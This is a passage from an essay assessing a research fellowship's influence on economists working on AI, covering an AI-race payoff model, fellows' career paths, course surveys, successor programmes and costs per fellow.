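A made-up example shows why it matters how close the rivals are. Suppose each government values winning at 100, losing at 50 and a disaster at 0. If two equally capable governments both play safe, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 75. If one cuts corners, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but it creates a 10% risk of disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.9 × (0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50) = 76.5, slightly better than playing safe. The other government has the same incentive. If both cut corners, their chances are even again, but each government's expected payoff falls to about 61 because there are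 now two separate risks of disaster.

Now suppose that one state is far ahead, with a 95% chance of winning, and that cutting corners would raise this only to 97%. Doing so would lower its expected payoff from 97.5 to about 89, so it has no reason to take the risk. The state behind has no reason to either if cutting corners would only raise its chance of winning from 5% to 7%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues call a race more decisive when a small lead in performance makes a larger difference to the chance of winning. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the example, if cutting corners raised a state's chance of beating an equal rival only from 50% to 55%, both states would do better to play safe.

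They also compare races in which capabilities are unknown, privately known or public. States compete less when they discover a wide gap between them, but have more reason to cut corners when they discover they are level. Sharing information about AI capabilities, for instance through inspections, could therefore make a race safer when one state is clearly ahead but more dangerous when the race is close.

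## How much of this can be credited to the fellowship?

The fellowship probably deserves only a little of the credit, though nobody seems to have measured its effect. It picked people who already wanted to do this kind of research and gave them a modest sum, often while they had other support. A former fellow who publishes a good paper on AI might have written the same paper without it.

### Would they have done it anyway?

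Trammell is the clearest example. The foundation hired him nine months before the first Global Priorities Fellows were due to be paid, so his work on AI and growth probably owes more to the job than to the stipend. Even the job may deserve only part of the credit, since the foundation presumably hired him because he was already promising.

Halperin, now at the University of Virginia, told the podcast Justified Posteriors that he read the futurist Ray Kurzweil in high school and assumed he had decades before any of it mattered. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020, two years before he became a fellow, he "freaked out a little bit for a week or two". He did not mention the fellowship when asked what had drawn him to AI. He said his research drew on some of the finance he had learned at AQR, an investment firm where he worked after college.

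The fellowship might still have given Halperin a reason to start publishing on AI when he did. People can worry about AI for years and yet write their theses on monetary policy, which is roughly what his biography as a fellow suggested he would do.

Maresca is a more promising case for the fellowship's influence. He was in the same cohort as Halperin, and his later papers on AI and interest rates take up the same question as Halperin's paper, so Halperin may have interested him in it. But Maresca may just as easily have read the paper online.

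For some fellows, this question has no clear answer even in principle. People who joined the Global Priorities Institute's summer visit in 2022 got the fellowship automatically. If one of them changed direction that year, the cause could have been the stipend, the supervision, the other visitors or none of these.

Fellows have left little public record of the fellowship, mostly lines on CVs and staff pages. Some may thank the foundation in their theses, but that would not be evidence of what they would have done without the money.

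### The missing evaluation

There is no known evaluation of the fellowship by the foundation, the Global Priorities Institute or a funder. Open Philanthropy's grant notice gives the amount and purpose, but no results. In its closing statement, the institute called its summer fellowship successful but gave no figures. For its programme for economists preparing for a PhD, it listed 14 places that alumni had gone on to at universities such as MIT, Stanford and Oxford.

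The nearest thing to an evaluation is a December 2024 comment by the outgoing director of the Global Priorities Institute. A reader of the institute's post about its new research agendas (Global Priorities Institute, 2024) had asked whether a lack of money explained why there was no fellowship that year. The director said it did not. The director explained that the programme had taken up a huge amount of researchers' time, all at one point in the year, and that the institute had noticed much higher "returns" from the top few participants than from the average one. The director added that an occasional, more selective programme could still reach the best students at some stage, because economics PhDs often last six years.

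The director did not explain how the institute had judged these returns, but the claim fits the careers of the known fellows, a few of whom account for most of the work on AI. It also makes the fellowship harder to credit, because the strongest participants are the most likely to have done well without help. If most of the value came from them, selection could explain most of it.

A better test would compare fellows with people who nearly became fellows. The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, did this for four American public-service fellowships in *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows’ career trajectories?*, using data on more than 2,000 applicants. In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to work in government than finalists with similar motivation, and a gap remained up to eight years after they started. Those programmes recruit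 people for public service, so a large effect is less surprising than it would be for a £5,000 stipend.

The foundation could have made a similar comparison with its own finalists, but one cohort would have been too small. Suppose that 10% of finalists and 20% of fellows went on to work on AI. With 37 people in each group, that gap could easily arise by chance. With 100 in each, it would be close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, but reaching 100 might have taken every fellow the foundation ever had.

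### The Oxford summer course

Survey evidence exists for another of the foundation's programmes, a summer course in Oxford called "Topics in Economic Theory and Global Prioritization" (ETGP). Trammell organised it and gave most of the lectures, the foundation sponsored it, and the institute helped run it. The course was mainly for economics graduate students, and attendees did not have to be Global Priorities Fellows.

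The first course ran from 20 August to 2 September 2022. *ETGP 2022* (Trammell 2022) reported that 179 people applied, 46 were accepted and 34 came for at least part of it. Sixteen of the 34 were doing or about to start an economics PhD. The course had two 90-minute lectures a day, with a weekend of background in philosophy and mathematics, then a week of macroeconomics and a week of microeconomics.

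Afterwards, 24 of the 34 attendees answered an anonymous survey. Eighteen said the course may have changed their research plans, including six who said it had or almost certainly had. The share of all attendees whose plans changed or almost certainly changed is between 18%, if none of the ten who did not reply changed their plans, and 47%, if all ten did.

Even the lower figure would be good for a two-week course, if the answers were accurate. But people who have just enjoyed a course may overestimate how much it will change what they do, and Trammell published the results within a month of its end, too early for anyone to have followed through. There was also no comparison group, and students who spend their summer on a course about global priorities may already be reconsidering their research.

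The most common changes were more interest in growth theory, in economic theory generally, in doing an economics PhD and in explicitly longtermist research. These were not especially about AI, though growth theory comes closest, since economists use it to study what would happen if machines could do most work.

Attendees most liked meeting people with similar interests and least liked the exercises, some of which had errors that made them unsolvable. Trammell concluded that a structured course could probably do more for young researchers than a less formal fellowship or reading group. He may be right, but he was judging his own course, and the survey did not compare it with a fellowship.

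AI was a small part of the first course. At least two of the 24 lectures were about it, one on AI and growth and one on game theory for AI governance. For 2023, Trammell planned to add a second lecture on AI and growth in place of one on quadratic funding, a method of matching small donations to public projects.

The course has a documented connection to the best-known paper by a former fellow. Chow and colleagues posted their work on interest rates four months after the course, and at the end they thank Trammell, Aschenbrenner and "participants at ETGP 2022", among others, for conversations or comments on drafts. The acknowledgement does not show that the idea came from Oxford, and Chow and colleagues may have arrived with a draft. Still, it is stronger evidence of the course's influence than any available for the fellowship, which it does not mention.

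### What came after

The course ran again in 2023. According to Forethought Foundation's *Topics in Economic Theory & Global Prioritization*, there would be no course in 2024, but the foundation hoped to bring it back. Instead, Trammell moved to Stanford and started a new course with Zachary Mazlish, one of Halperin's co-authors on the interest-rate paper. They advertised its content as in many ways an extension of the AI material from Oxford.

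The new course ran for two weeks in August 2025 and was entirely about transformative AI. Tuition was free, and the organisers hoped to help with travel, room and board. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, 48 students attended, 32 of whom were doing or about to start economics PhDs. The lectures covered the automation of production and research, finance, AI safety, governance and the risk of extinction. The reading included Trammell and Aschenbrenner on extinction risk and work by Emery-Xu on races between states, so former fellows' research was helping to train other economists.

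The lab did not run the course in summer 2026. The slides and most of the recordings are free online, and prospective students can ask to hear about any similar programme.

Halperin leads a fellowship with the payments company Stripe that looks much like the old one. The Stripe Economics of AI Fellowship offered graduate students and early-career researchers at least $10,000, a conference in San Francisco and possible access to data from Stripe and its customers. Applicants needed no experience in the field and no project proposal. Graduate students could ask for extra money to replace a term's teaching, which would free up time that the old £5,000 stipend probably could not. The main difference is that Stripe wanted research on the economics of AI, particularly transformative AI.

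Applications for the first round closed in April 2025. Stripe had planned for 15 to 20 fellows, and Halperin later put the number at 24 or 25. About six months in, he was asked whether the fellowship had generated any papers and replied, "No counterfactual papers yet", meaning none that would not have existed otherwise. Fellows were already publishing good work, but he did not credit the programme for it. There is no sign of a call for applications in 2026.

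An economics student looking for something similar therefore has fewer options than this history suggests. One is *Economics of TAI Fast-Track*, a five-day course from BlueDot, which teaches people about AI safety. Each course has 20 places, and BlueDot was accepting rolling applications in May 2026. The course is an introduction for economists and does not support thesis work. For people finishing a PhD, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab advertised a two-year post, *Full-Time Postdoctoral Fellow*, on economics and transformative AI, starting in autumn 2026 and paying $85,000 to $90,000 a year.

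For philosophers, the closest equivalent may be the Future Impact Group (FIG), which runs research fellowships. Mehta and Dawes's *Our Vision for FIG* lists "Philosophy for Safe AI" among the group's areas, including questions such as whether AI can be conscious and how to act on limited information, and invites expressions of interest in future rounds. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where Thornley was once a philosophy fellow, scheduled a fellowship in San Francisco from 1 June to 21 August 2026 for researchers who wanted to turn their work towards AI.

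### What a cohort cost

The fellowship was cheap. Stipends for the Forethought Foundation's 37 fellows of 2022 came to at most £185,000, or £370,000 if all renewed for a second year. Events, coaching and staff were extra, and the director's complaint about researchers' time suggests that stipends may not have been the main cost, at least after the merger.

The 37 stipends were worth roughly $233,000 if each was about $6,300, the figure on de Font-Reaulx's CV. Stripe's basic grants to 24 fellows, all of whom had applied to work on AI, would have cost a similar amount, $240,000.

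Only two of the 37 are known to have moved into AI. If the fellowship deserved full credit for both, the stipends would work out at £92,500 per person. If it raised each one's chance of entering the field by only ten percentage points, the cost per additional person would be £925,000. Both figures count the whole cohort's stipends as spending on AI, even though the programme mostly supported other research. The tenfold difference between them depends on how much the fellowship influenced the two fellows' move into AI, which nobody measured.

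### No new interventions?

The foundation's stated mission was to promote academic research, including research that criticised longtermism. A philosophy student who spent the stipend on a paper against longtermism would have been doing what the foundation asked. One complaint about the foundation is that in six years it did not find a single new, practical and promising way to improve the long-term future. That would be a serious failure for an organisation set up to look for one, but this was not the foundation's stated mission.

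By that standard, the fellowship has some results. The Global Priorities Institute's closing statement lists publications by at least six fellows, including Kosonen on tiny probabilities, Heikkinen on moral objections to longtermism, and Bernard and two co-authors on estimating a policy's long-term effects without long-term data. Here too, it is hard to tell how much the fellowship contributed. Harry Lloyd's paper on discounting the future, for example, is dated 2021, the year before he joined the 2022 cohort.

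The complaint is still partly fair, because the foundation also wanted researchers to work out what longtermism means for decisions today. A few fellows did. John and MacAskill wrote a paper on reforming political institutions to benefit the long term, though proposals to represent future generations in politics are older than the foundation. Trammell argued that donors who care equally about all generations should be willing to invest their money for a long time before giving it away. Chow and colleagues argued that donors who expect transformative AI sooner than markets do may instead do better to borrow now and give the money to work such as AI safety.
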